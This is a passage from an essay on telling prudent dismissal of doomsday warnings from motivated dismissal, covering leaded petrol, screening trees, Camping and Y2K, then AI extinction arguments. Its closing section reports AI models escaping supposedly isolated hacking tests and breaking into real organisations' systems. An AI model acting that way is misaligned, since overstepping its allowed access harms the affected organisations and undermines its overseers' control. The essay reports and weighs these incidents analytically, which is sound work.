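The doubter thinks the study is probably worthless and the believer thinks it is probably sound, although both have reasoned correctly. So a harsh opinion of the evidence for a doomsday claim doesn't by itself show motivated dismissal. But the doubter should still become more worried, raising their estimate of the risk from 10% to 25%. It is more suspicious if someone hears new evidence of danger, can't find anything wrong with it except its conclusion, and doesn't become any more worried.

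Most people seem to change their views in response to evidence. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes a new version of the death penalty experiment, run in 2014, in which 683 people read reports that supported capital punishment, opposed it, or favoured neither side. The reports changed both what people believed about the death penalty and how much they supported it. People may therefore dislike evidence against their view and still learn from it.

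The objection that people started with different beliefs is weaker against Campbell and Kay's experiment. They assigned the remedies at random, so Republicans who read about a carbon tax should have begun with much the same beliefs about warming as those who read about green technology. Something about the remedy caused their responses to differ, whether dislike of it or distrust of anyone who would propose it.

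### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after exposure to the additive, some after violent hallucinations. A company manager suggested that the men had gone mad from overwork. Thomas Midgley, who had led the discovery, washed his hands in the additive and inhaled its vapour in front of reporters, although he had needed time off the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

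In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the larger danger from leaded gasoline was to the public. He expected lead from exhaust fumes to poison people so gradually that nearly every car would be using the fuel before anyone noticed. At a government conference that May, an executive of the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the lead additive, called the additive an apparent "gift of God".

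A committee of independent doctors then examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. After seven months it reported no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that this conclusion might not hold as more people used the fuel, and asked the government to keep studying the fuel's effects. The government did very little, and for about four decades most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a medical adviser to Ethyl whose laboratory depended on industry money.

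The industry passed one test by saying what evidence would end its dismissal. Kehoe promised in 1925 that the companies would stop selling the additive if anyone could show that it was a danger to the public. But his employers also paid for most of the research that might have produced that evidence, so they largely controlled whether anyone looked for it, which made the promise much less meaningful. The industry also held critics to a much higher standard of proof than itself. It treated seven months of data as enough to reassure the public, but expected critics to prove a slow poisoning that might take decades to show.

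In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Kehoe had treated widespread lead as normal because he found it in nearly everyone he examined. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman and others linked quite low levels of lead in children to lower intelligence scores. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, as the United States phased lead out of petrol and food-can solder. The European Environment Agency counts leaded petrol among the "widely accepted tragedies", although the alarm about it was not a doomsday claim.

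General Motors changed its position before most of this evidence came in. It had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 its president called for petrol without lead, mainly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that the company planned to use to meet new pollution laws. This suggests that the company's earlier position had depended a good deal on its interests, though it doesn't prove that its managers had changed their minds about the health risk or had ever lied about it.

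The example of the independent doctors shows that an honest person could have reached the industry's conclusion in 1926. Few cars used the fuel then, and nobody could measure the effects of small doses on children. The doctors called their answer provisional and wanted somebody to keep checking, which was the part of their report the industry had least reason to like. Like the coffee story, leaded petrol is a single hand-picked case, so it can't show how often companies with a stake in the outcome are wrong to dismiss a warning.

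### One bias against another

People who issue warnings can have motives beyond the money and followers that critics usually mention. Someone who already wants a remedy may believe in the problem too easily. The Bangor Daily News notes that liberals worried much more about intruders when they heard that gun control would reduce the danger than when they heard it would increase it. Kahan and colleagues expect people who distrust industry to accept claims that industry is dangerous as readily as its admirers reject them. A campaigner who has always wanted people to consume less should therefore ask whether the climate would still seem as dangerous if the best remedy were a thousand new nuclear reactors.

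Either side of a dispute can accuse the other of bias. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander notes that a supporter of a Moon colony might have read too much science fiction or been swayed by Boeing's lobbying, while an opponent might hate technology or care only about the next few years. On his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, he applies the same point to warnings. If one person says that humans are biased towards worrying too much, another can say that they are biased towards ignoring problems. Both biases probably exist, and naming them doesn't show which is stronger in a given case.

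People also mainly notice biases that work against them. Alexander mentions an experiment in which supporters of Israel and of the Palestinians watched the same video, meant to be neutral, and each side thought it favoured the other. The person with the most at stake also isn't always the worst judge. Alexander imagines King Edward debating with a Jew whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has far more to lose, but it would be absurd to discount his arguments for that reason.

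Measuring bias can help tell prudent filtering from motivated dismissal. Slate Star Codex accepts a charge of bias if the bias can be measured, if the charge tells the listener something new, or if there is a less biased source to use instead. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero's 1998 study of 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health met all three conditions. Of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it didn't, compared with 13% of the others. A reader who knows this should give almost no weight to an industry-linked review that finds no harm, and can read the 75 reviews without industry links instead. If researchers with ties to environmental groups had found harm far more often than independent ones, the same method would have shown a bias towards alarm.

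A person's past forecasts can also show whether they overestimate or underestimate danger. If they assigned a 10% chance to each of 200 warnings, about 20 should have come true. If only four did, they worry too much, and if 60 did, they don't worry enough. A change of interest is also informative, as with General Motors, if the evidence stayed roughly the same over that time. None of this requires guessing what another person is thinking.

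Alexander thinks people should look for bias mainly in themselves, because they know more about their own motives and can do something about them. He suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books and looks for the best arguments in them. The laboratory director could likewise ask the most careful critic of virus research for their best paper, and decide before reading it what it would have to show to change the director's mind.

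The director's refusal doesn't make the warning any more likely to be true. Suppose an astrologer writes that a virus will escape from the laboratory on 3 March and kill everyone, and the director throws the letter away because closing the building would mean losing a job. The director's reason is bad, but ignoring the letter is still right because astrology can't predict accidents. The dismissal rule can be sound for some set of claims even if many people who use it are protecting their salaries. Someone who learns of the director's motive should treat the director's opinion, like the ferry owner's warning, as no evidence either way, and ask a virologist who has no stake in the laboratory.

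## Replacing blanket dismissal with a short screening procedure

Someone who gives up the dismissal rule still can't study every warning. Paramedics have a similar problem after a disaster, when there are more injured people than they can examine properly. In New York on 11 September 2001, they used a procedure called START to decide whom to treat first:

1. Can the patient walk? If so, treatment can wait.
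2. Is the patient breathing? If not, treat at once.
3. Is the breathing rate below 30 a minute? If not, treat at once.
4. Is there a pulse at the wrist, and does colour return within two seconds after pressing the skin? If not, treat at once.
5. Can the patient follow simple commands? If so, treatment can wait. If not, treat at once.

*A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) uses START as an example of a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions asked in a fixed order. One answer to each question ends the inquiry, and at the last question both answers do. Five questions therefore give six exits, whereas a full decision tree, with an exit for every combination of answers, would have 32. People using START don't weigh one answer against another, so a patient who can walk has to wait, regardless of their pulse.

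Stopping early saves time and may also improve the decision. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) argues that when people are very unsure how reliable their clues are, adding clues beyond a certain point worsens their judgement, even if gathering them takes no time or effort. People who know the reliability well should use every clue, but people judging doomsday claims are usually very unsure of it.

### How the exits trade misses for false alarms

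Suppose someone has three independent questions, each answered "yes" for 80% of real dangers and 20% of false ones. For each of the first two questions, they can either raise the alarm on a "yes" or dismiss the warning on a "no". The answer to the third question decides any remaining warnings.

| Exit at the first question | Exit at the second question | Real dangers missed | False warnings that raise the alarm |
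|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on "yes" | Alarm on "yes" | 0.8% | 49% |
| Alarm on "yes" | Dismiss on "no" | 7% | 23% |
| Dismiss on "no" | Alarm on "yes" | 23% | 7% |
| Dismiss on "no" | Dismiss on "no" | 49% | 0.8% |

The rows have the same questions and differ only in their exits. Luan and colleagues prove that when two trees ask the same questions in the same order, the first exit at which they differ determines which tree is more likely to raise an alarm, whatever the later exits are. With five questions of equal quality, one alarm exit followed by three dismissal exits gives 12% misses and 20% false alarms. One dismissal exit followed by three alarm exits gives 20% misses and 12% false alarms, even though it has more alarm exits.

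Emergency doctors have used a decision tree with an early alarm exit for patients with severe chest pain. A certain change in the electrocardiogram sends a patient straight to coronary care. Otherwise, patients whose main complaint isn't chest pain go to an ordinary bed, and the rest go to coronary care if they have any of five other danger signs. The early alarm exit makes sense because putting a heart attack patient in an ordinary bed is much worse than wasting a place in coronary care. In the 89 cases its designers built it from, the tree missed nobody who needed coronary care. A tree with alarm exits at both of the first two questions would also have missed nobody, but it would have sent many more people to coronary care unnecessarily.

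Such trees have done well in other fields. In *FFTrees*, Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) found that the trees predicted outcomes in ten real datasets about as well as regression and random forests, a machine-learning method. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a Bank of England paper, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) report a similar result for bank failures.

Soldiers at checkpoints must also decide quickly whether an approaching car is a threat. Science News' *Decision tree for soldiers could reduce civilian deaths* reports that two researchers applied a decision tree to 1,053 encounters in Afghanistan and concluded that it would have cut civilian casualties from 204 to 78. All the vehicles in those encounters were harmless, so they can't show how many attackers the tree would have let through. This problem is worse for a tree that screens doomsday claims, because nobody has a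 set of true ones to test it on.

### A tree for doomsday claims

Three questions are enough for a first screen.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do relevant specialists accept the mechanism as possible? | Ask the next question | Ignore |
| Have the warner's smaller, checkable predictions held? | Investigate | Ask the next question |
| Is there a cheap precaution worth taking now? | Take it and investigate | Watch for a named sign |

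The answer to the first question is "yes" if specialists accept that the disaster could happen in the way the warner describes, even if they don't expect it to. Their field has to match the claim. Scientific American's *To Fight Misinformation, We Need to Teach That Science Is Dynamic* points out that a life scientist is unlikely to be a good authority on how polar ice sheets raise sea levels. If no specialist has looked at the claim, the answer is "no" for now, because otherwise anyone could pass by inventing a mechanism too obscure for anybody to have studied.

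The second question is about things that people can already check, such as a measurement or a smaller accident. If the person giving the warning has no track record, the answer is "no", and the reader moves on to the third question instead of dismissing the claim.

The third question matters because an investigation is more useful when people can act on the answer. A slight chance of danger justifies a cheap precaution. If the only remedy is ruinously expensive and the warner has no record of accurate warnings, waiting for more evidence is usually better.

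Each exit leads to a different amount of work:

- **Ignore.** Spend no more time on the claim unless somebody reports a discovery that bears on the mechanism.
- **Watch.** Write down a sign that should appear if the warner is right and probably won't otherwise, and return to the claim only if it does.
- **Investigate.** Have somebody competent examine the particulars. This is not the same as heeding the warning.

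Paul Ehrlich's 2023 forecast that civilisation as we know it would end within a few decades may be worth watching. Some specialists accept that failing harvests could bring down a civilisation, but Ehrlich's earlier forecasts did badly, and there is no obvious cheap precaution against such a broad danger. A reader could decide to reconsider the forecast if the world's grain harvest per person falls five years in a row.

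### Ten thousand invented warnings

To test whether screening is worthwhile, suppose that 10 out of 10,000 warnings are true. The loss is 1 unit for heeding a false warning, 500 for missing a true one, and 0.01 for each check. The check passes 80% of the true warnings and 5% of the false ones, and people heed whatever passes.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
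|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every warning | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Heed every warning | 0 | 9,990 | 0 | 9,990 |
| Check every warning | 100 | about 500 | 1,000 | about 1,600 |

Checking warnings leads to less than a third of the loss that comes from dismissing them all. Yet only 8 of the roughly 508 warnings that pass the check are true, so anyone who judged it by how often it led to a false alarm would think it was useless. In practice, people would investigate those 508 before acting. If the investigations were always correct and each added 0.1 to the loss, the total would still fall to about 1,150.

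Even a poor check can be worth making. If *h* is the share of true warnings it catches, it costs the same as blanket dismissal when:

100 + 500 + 5,000 × (1 − *h*) = 5,000, so *h* = 12%

Below about 12%, checking stops paying. This assumes that the check still passes only 5% of false warnings.

The result depends much more on how rare true warnings are. If only one of the 10,000 were true, dismissing everything would cost 500 and checking about 700. If two were true, dismissal would cost 1,000 and checking about 800. Someone who had good reason to think that only one in 10,000 is true, and who accepted the other costs, would therefore be right to dismiss them all.

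These costs also help to choose the exits. Luan and colleagues give a formula from signal-detection theory for how strong the evidence must be before it is worth raising the alarm. For this example, the evidence should be more likely to come from a true warning than from a false one by a factor of at least:

(1 / 500) × (9,990 / 10) ≈ 2

This is the threshold formula, *F*/(*F* + *M*), restated in terms of evidence. A miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, but false warnings are 999 times as common as true ones. These nearly cancel out, which favours a tree that leans slightly towards dismissal. With the three 80% questions from earlier, a dismissal exit followed by an alarm exit, as in the doomsday tree, gives a total loss of about 2,000, including the loss from the check itself. The other three arrangements all give larger losses. If a miss counted as a loss of 5,000, raising the alarm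 at the first "yes" to any question would give the lowest total loss.

### Camping and three other warnings

Harold Camping, the president of an American Christian radio network, announced that Judgement Day would begin on 21 May 2011. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) explains how he arrived at the year. Camping dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC. In Genesis, God gives seven days' warning of the flood, and a later book of the Bible says that a thousand years are like a day, so Camping expected the end 7,000 years after the flood. He reached 2011 by accounting for the lack of a year 0, which William Miller had overlooked in his own calculation. Camping's network spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

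The claim fails at the first question. Geologists knew of no way for the age of Noah's flood to determine the date when great earthquakes would start. Most Christian authorities also rejected the date, so the claim would still fail if the relevant specialists were people who study the Bible. Critics often quoted a verse that says no man knows the day. Camping would have done badly on the second question too, since a book he published in 1992 had suggested September 1994 as the date, though with less confidence.

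The tree has no question about whether people sincerely believe a warning, because sincere believers can be wrong, as Camping's followers were. In the two weeks before 21 May, Augenblick and colleagues offered 23 of them a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum four weeks later. Nearly all preferred the $5 to any later amount up to $500. The researchers made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but don't set a date, and the typical Adventist was willing to wait for $7. By the researchers' calculation, the typical follower of Camping was at least 98.6% sure that the world was about to end. Two hours after the predicted time, the moderator of a followers' online forum suggested that the Rapture would instead begin at midnight in Jerusalem.

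Here is how the tree handles Camping's claim and three other warnings, using what people knew at the time.

| Warning | Accepted mechanism? | Predictions held? | Cheap precaution? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping, 2011 | No | Not needed | Not needed | Ignore |
| Collider black holes, 2008 | No | Not needed | Not needed | Ignore |
| Y2K, 1998 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Investigate |
| Ozone depletion, 1974 | Yes | No record yet | Yes | Take it and investigate |

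Physicists accepted that the collider might make tiny black holes, but not that these could destroy the Earth. Y2K passes the screening because engineers had set clocks forward and seen real systems fail, as they had predicted. Passing means that the claim that society would collapse should go to people who could test the chips in power stations and lifts, not that the claim is true. By the end of 1999, those people expected far fewer failures.

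In 1974 Rowland and Molina had made no successful predictions about the ozone layer, but replacing many spray cans with pumps or roll-on sticks was a cheap precaution, though manufacturers would have disputed that. The screening procedure would have led to that precaution and an investigation 11 years before British scientists reported the ozone hole.

These results are not evidence that the tree works, because it was easy to choose questions that fit four cases whose outcomes were already known. Three questions can make 24 trees, since there are six orders and four sets of exits for each order. If 24 trees each sorted the four cases by coin toss, there would be a 79% chance that at least one got all four right. A fair test would fix the questions in advance and give old warnings to people who don't know what happened next. Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms, with the names disguised,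 would be a good place to start.

The tree also fails on the atomic bomb, because someone using either it or the four checks for warnings about new technology would have dismissed the idea in 1933 and singled it out only in 1939.

### Who does the checking

A reader can get through the tree in a few minutes only if other people have already done the difficult part. If a million people each spent an hour studying the physics of black holes, most would still be unable to judge the calculations. Ten physicists working for a month would judge them much better in a total of about 1,600 hours, and readers would then need to know only whom to trust.

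*Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information* recommends that people who can't evaluate a scientific claim themselves evaluate its source instead, by asking whether it has the relevant knowledge, follows the rules of its profession and cares about other people's interests. In *Marginalizing Misinformation*, Allchin (2023) turns a similar idea into a fast-and-frugal tree for school students. Students ask whether the source is credible, whether it has relevant expertise and whether most experts agree. They can also rely on professional science journalists, who do much of this vetting for them.

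Allchin's tree draws on *Science Education in an Age of Misinformation* (Osborne, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022), which gives an example of why outsiders shouldn't start with the evidence. In 2014, climate sceptics pointed out that sea ice had expanded, which seems odd in a warming world. Few readers could have known that fresh meltwater floats on seawater and freezes at a higher temperature. Professional fact-checkers typically leave an unfamiliar web page within 30 seconds to find out who is behind it.

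But a screen for ordinary scientific claims may be too strict for rare, catastrophic dangers. Osborne and colleagues ask about conflicts of interest first, and suggest treating much of what a source with a conflict says like a paid advertisement. That would have counted against Martyn Thomas, the Y2K consultant, although the faults he described were easy to check. Allchin's final question would have counted against Rowland and Molina in 1974, because most scientists didn't yet agree with them. Asking only whether specialists consider the mechanism possible lets such warnings through, but it also lets through more false alarms.

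Relying on specialists also works only if some of them have examined the claim. The experts in Alexander's essay privately relied on a rule of thumb instead. A written analysis that gives its reasons, such as the physicists' reports on colliders, deserves much more weight than an eminent person's quick dismissal.

People who create a risk should do more than the public to investigate it. When no specialist has examined a claim, a member of the public can reasonably ignore it, but a laboratory about to switch on the machine in question can hire specialists to examine it. The laboratory near New York did this before its collider opened in 2000. A laboratory's own staff may want a particular answer, so it also helps if people who don't depend on the laboratory for money or promotion can check the report.

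### Warners who learn the questions

A short, public list of questions is easy to prepare for. Allchin warns that a fancy title or an impressive affiliation may be part of a disguise, and people who issue doomsday claims could hire a specialist to call their mechanism possible. A reader can make this harder by looking for specialists those people didn't choose. People who want a real warning dismissed can also hire specialists to reject it. The lead industry, for example, paid for most of the research on whether its product was dangerous.

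The second question is even easier to exploit. Someone who predicts that a magnitude 7 earthquake will strike somewhere in the world next year will almost certainly be right, because there are usually more than ten a year. A warner can also make 20 predictions, each with an even chance of coming true, and then advertise only the ten or so that did. A prediction should therefore count only if the warner published it beforehand and people who doubted the theory expected it to fail. The third question can be exploited too, because anyone selling emergency food can offer a cheap precaution.

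In the invented example, the screen passes 5% of false warnings. If the people making them learned to get 39% through, screening would be no better than dismissing every warning. Whoever runs the screen would then have to make the questions harder, which would probably exclude some honest people who lack the money or contacts to answer them.

Some of this adaptation would be useful, though. If a movement starts publishing forecasts for the next two years just to pass the second question, other people can use them to test its theory.

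## Applying the procedure to warnings about AI

The best-known doomsday claim of the 2020s is that artificial intelligence will kill everyone. In the usual version, companies build systems that are better than people at nearly everything, including designing AI. The systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend, nobody can stop them, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Nobody knows yet whether this is true, so it is a harder test of the earlier steps than Y2K or the collider, whose outcomes we know.

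### Half of the large animals

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and looked at how often each kind ended in extinction, or in a failure that might serve as a proxy for it. These are some of the results over 50 years.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A new species far more capable than its neighbours | Share of other species it wipes out | 0 to 67% |
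| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of extinction, given none so far | 0.6% to 6% |
| Cars, medicines and other products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 to 59% |

The estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined. The overall average is about 4% with an ordinary mean and about 0.03% with a geometric mean, which gives small estimates more influence.

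Much of the spread comes from how we count. About half of all large animal species died out after humans reached their part of the world, which suggests a risk of 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and the other seven haven't caused any extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divides by eight and gets 6%. Dividing by the 450 or so species of primate gives 0.1%. The row for inventions also depends on how we count. With no extinctions among *n* inventions, the formula gives a risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is about 0.6% for 80 separate inventions but about 6% if we group them into seven categories.

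Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers the figures as a starting point. They do support the modest conclusions that the risk is too large for worrying about it to amount to a Pascal's mugging, and that most of the classes don't justify putting the chance of doom above 50%.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that none of these classes is close enough to help. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from the fate of the mammoths about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

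Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that trusting forecasters with good records solves this problem. They compare two forecasters who know the true chance of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but reports 1% whenever the true chance is lower. By their calculation, we would have to score around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score. So a forecaster could have an excellent record on elections and still exaggerate the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold.

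This is a strong argument against treating anyone's 3% estimate as a measurement. But it also applies to an estimate of one in a million, because nobody would survive to record that it was wrong. And if no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to serve as evidence, then failed prophecies don't either, so a person can't accept this argument and also dismiss AI risk because past prophecies failed. Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is public policy. They think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on guesses that reasonable people reject. That argument is about what governments should do, and it leaves open whether the danger is real.

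### An AI messiah

*The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022) puts AI in a very different class. Briggs imagines a man who says that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200, and that we will have heaven on earth if we prepare and perish if we don't. To Briggs, most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety seemed to have the same form. Since every earlier claim of that form had failed, Briggs gave these arguments almost no weight, and didn't think surveys of experts from the community making the claim should change this.

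One reader replied with other warnings that could belong to the same class: a physicist who warns in 1942 that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor who warns in January 2020 that a new disease could kill millions, and a scout who tells the Aztec emperor in 1519 that strangers have landed in giant boats. The emperor's priests had a terrible record as forecasters, but the strangers still destroyed his empire. These examples are as hand-picked as the story about coffee, so they can't supply a base rate. But they show that Briggs defines his class by the form of the story and ignores how the disaster would happen.

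The same reader doubted that there have been many independent messianic claims, since most religions have no returning saviour and many modern saviour stories may borrow from Christianity. If so, a hundred failed claims may be evidence of only a few separate mistakes.

The form of a story is weak evidence of whether it is true. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council lists the stages that religious and AI apocalypses share, including a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when human survival is at stake, and a rescue. An accurate warning about an asteroid on course for the Earth would have the same stages. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student essay, argues that climate scientists deserve more trust because AI predictions resemble Christian ones and climate predictions don't. A reader asked in reply whether the person who proposed the greenhouse effect in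 1824, long before temperatures rose, was closer to a prophet than to a scientist.

In a comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, Briggs still called the resemblance "at minimum an exceptional coincidence", but he was interested in Jason Wagner's explanation that the danger might be real and so unfamiliar that people describe it with the nearest story they know. If so, a listener should distrust the vivid details more than the underlying argument, which is close to Landau-Taylor's advice.

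### A search for failed predictions

A more direct complaint is that people who warn about AI have already raised false alarms. The journalist Kevin Roose has said that people discount the warnings because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". But each new system is usually more capable than the last, so the safe releases resemble the patient's rising doses more than repeated trials of the same dose.

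In early 2025 Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who takes the danger seriously, went looking for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had failed. None of the critics Hastings-Woodhouse read had cited one, so she asked on Twitter. Nobody sent one that met her standard, but people did make some weaker accusations:

- In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 arithmetic operations, because they might threaten human survival if badly misaligned. Companies had already released models above the lower limit.
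- Someone said that Stop AI, a protest group, had once claimed that any model above 10^23 operations risked sudden extinction, and had later deleted the claim. Hastings-Woodhouse couldn't confirm this but found it believable.
- OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, delayed the release of an early model, GPT-2, as too dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse found this accusation the easiest to answer, because the company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse and had not predicted a catastrophe.

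Hastings-Woodhouse is right that a proposal to regulate something isn't a prediction that it will kill everyone, since a person can support a rule because of a 1% risk. But she is an advocate, and she ran the search and decided what counted. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and by her own account her followers were mostly on her side of the debate.

The search also missed a good example of a failed doomsday claim with a deadline. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the most prominent people warning about AI, expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. He was about 20 then, and the threat he predicted wasn't AI. The researcher Ben Garfinkel drew attention to the prediction in 2022.

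Most of the better-known forecasts are still unresolved in December 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that machines would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. In 2017 Yudkowsky took $100 from the economist Bryan Caplan and agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world before 2030. Hastings-Woodhouse made a useful commitment when she wrote that if AI capable of overpowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years, which means by 2035, it will be fair to say that her side cried wolf.

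Few dated predictions of extinction by AI have failed, none have come true, and most are for dates that haven't arrived. This record is too short to discredit the people who warn about AI, but it isn't evidence that they are reliable either.

### Smaller predictions

Smaller predictions that people can already check are more informative. Several prominent people have been wrong about what AI would be unable to do. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said no system trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could answer questions about this. In January 2023 Caplan bet that no AI would earn As on five of six of his economics exams by 2029. Less than three months later, GPT-4 earned an A on one.

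Optimistic predictions about AI have also failed. Herbert Simon, whose work on bounded rationality inspired the research on heuristics, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but it wasn't. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's own code contributions in September, about a year after Amodei's deadline.

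A forecasting tournament in 2022 gives a less selective comparison. It brought together AI experts, specialists in other dangers, and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to change one another's minds and mostly failed. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

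In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the questions whose deadlines had passed. The superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. That result counts modestly against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would improve. It doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction, and the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of the long-range risks.

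These mistakes do weaken a common reason for calm, that AI can't do something a catastrophe would require. LeCun had no proof that a system trained on text couldn't learn about tables. Like Rutherford in 1933, he didn't know how it could happen.

### Research that speeds itself up

Part of the doomsday argument is that AI will speed up its own development, perhaps until people can't keep up. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether this had begun. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR's staff use Claude for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

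METR estimated that, on the main index, Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

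METR tentatively guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess and the 1.9 figure are right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The result surprised some of the people best placed to predict it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks AI is likely to kill everyone if it begins improving itself this quickly, and so isn't a neutral reader. But when a result exceeds what investigators expected, it's less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

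Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Progress has also been uneven. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor wasn't surprised, and welcomed the more open-ended tests. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for decisions about what to research next. This may still slow progress, although METR saw no obvious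 bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Suppose the argument for extinction has four steps: AI takes over AI research, this produces systems far more capable than people, their makers lose control of them, and the systems kill everyone. If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the probability of all four is 6.25%. Certainty about the first step would double that to 12.5%. METR's findings make the first step more likely without making it certain, and they do little to support the last two. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low.

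### Tests that reached real computers

Two disclosures provide more direct evidence about control. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and reported three incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

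By September Anthropic had found a fourth case, which it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each time, Anthropic was testing how well a Claude model could hack. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the test wrongly and the model was online. It then broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

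The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience when it deliberately gave the AI model Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

How alarming this is depends on another choice of class. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents, or one in 120 million. The British figure is about one in five. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, while the British runs were all hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, so neither figure is the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so its count depends on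 one Claude model detecting another's misconduct.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models, one of which was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Amodei and several other researchers had raised much the same worry in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), that a system with a narrow goal would do damage nobody had told it to avoid. People who gave that warning deserve partial credit, since they correctly predicted the kind of harm and its cause.

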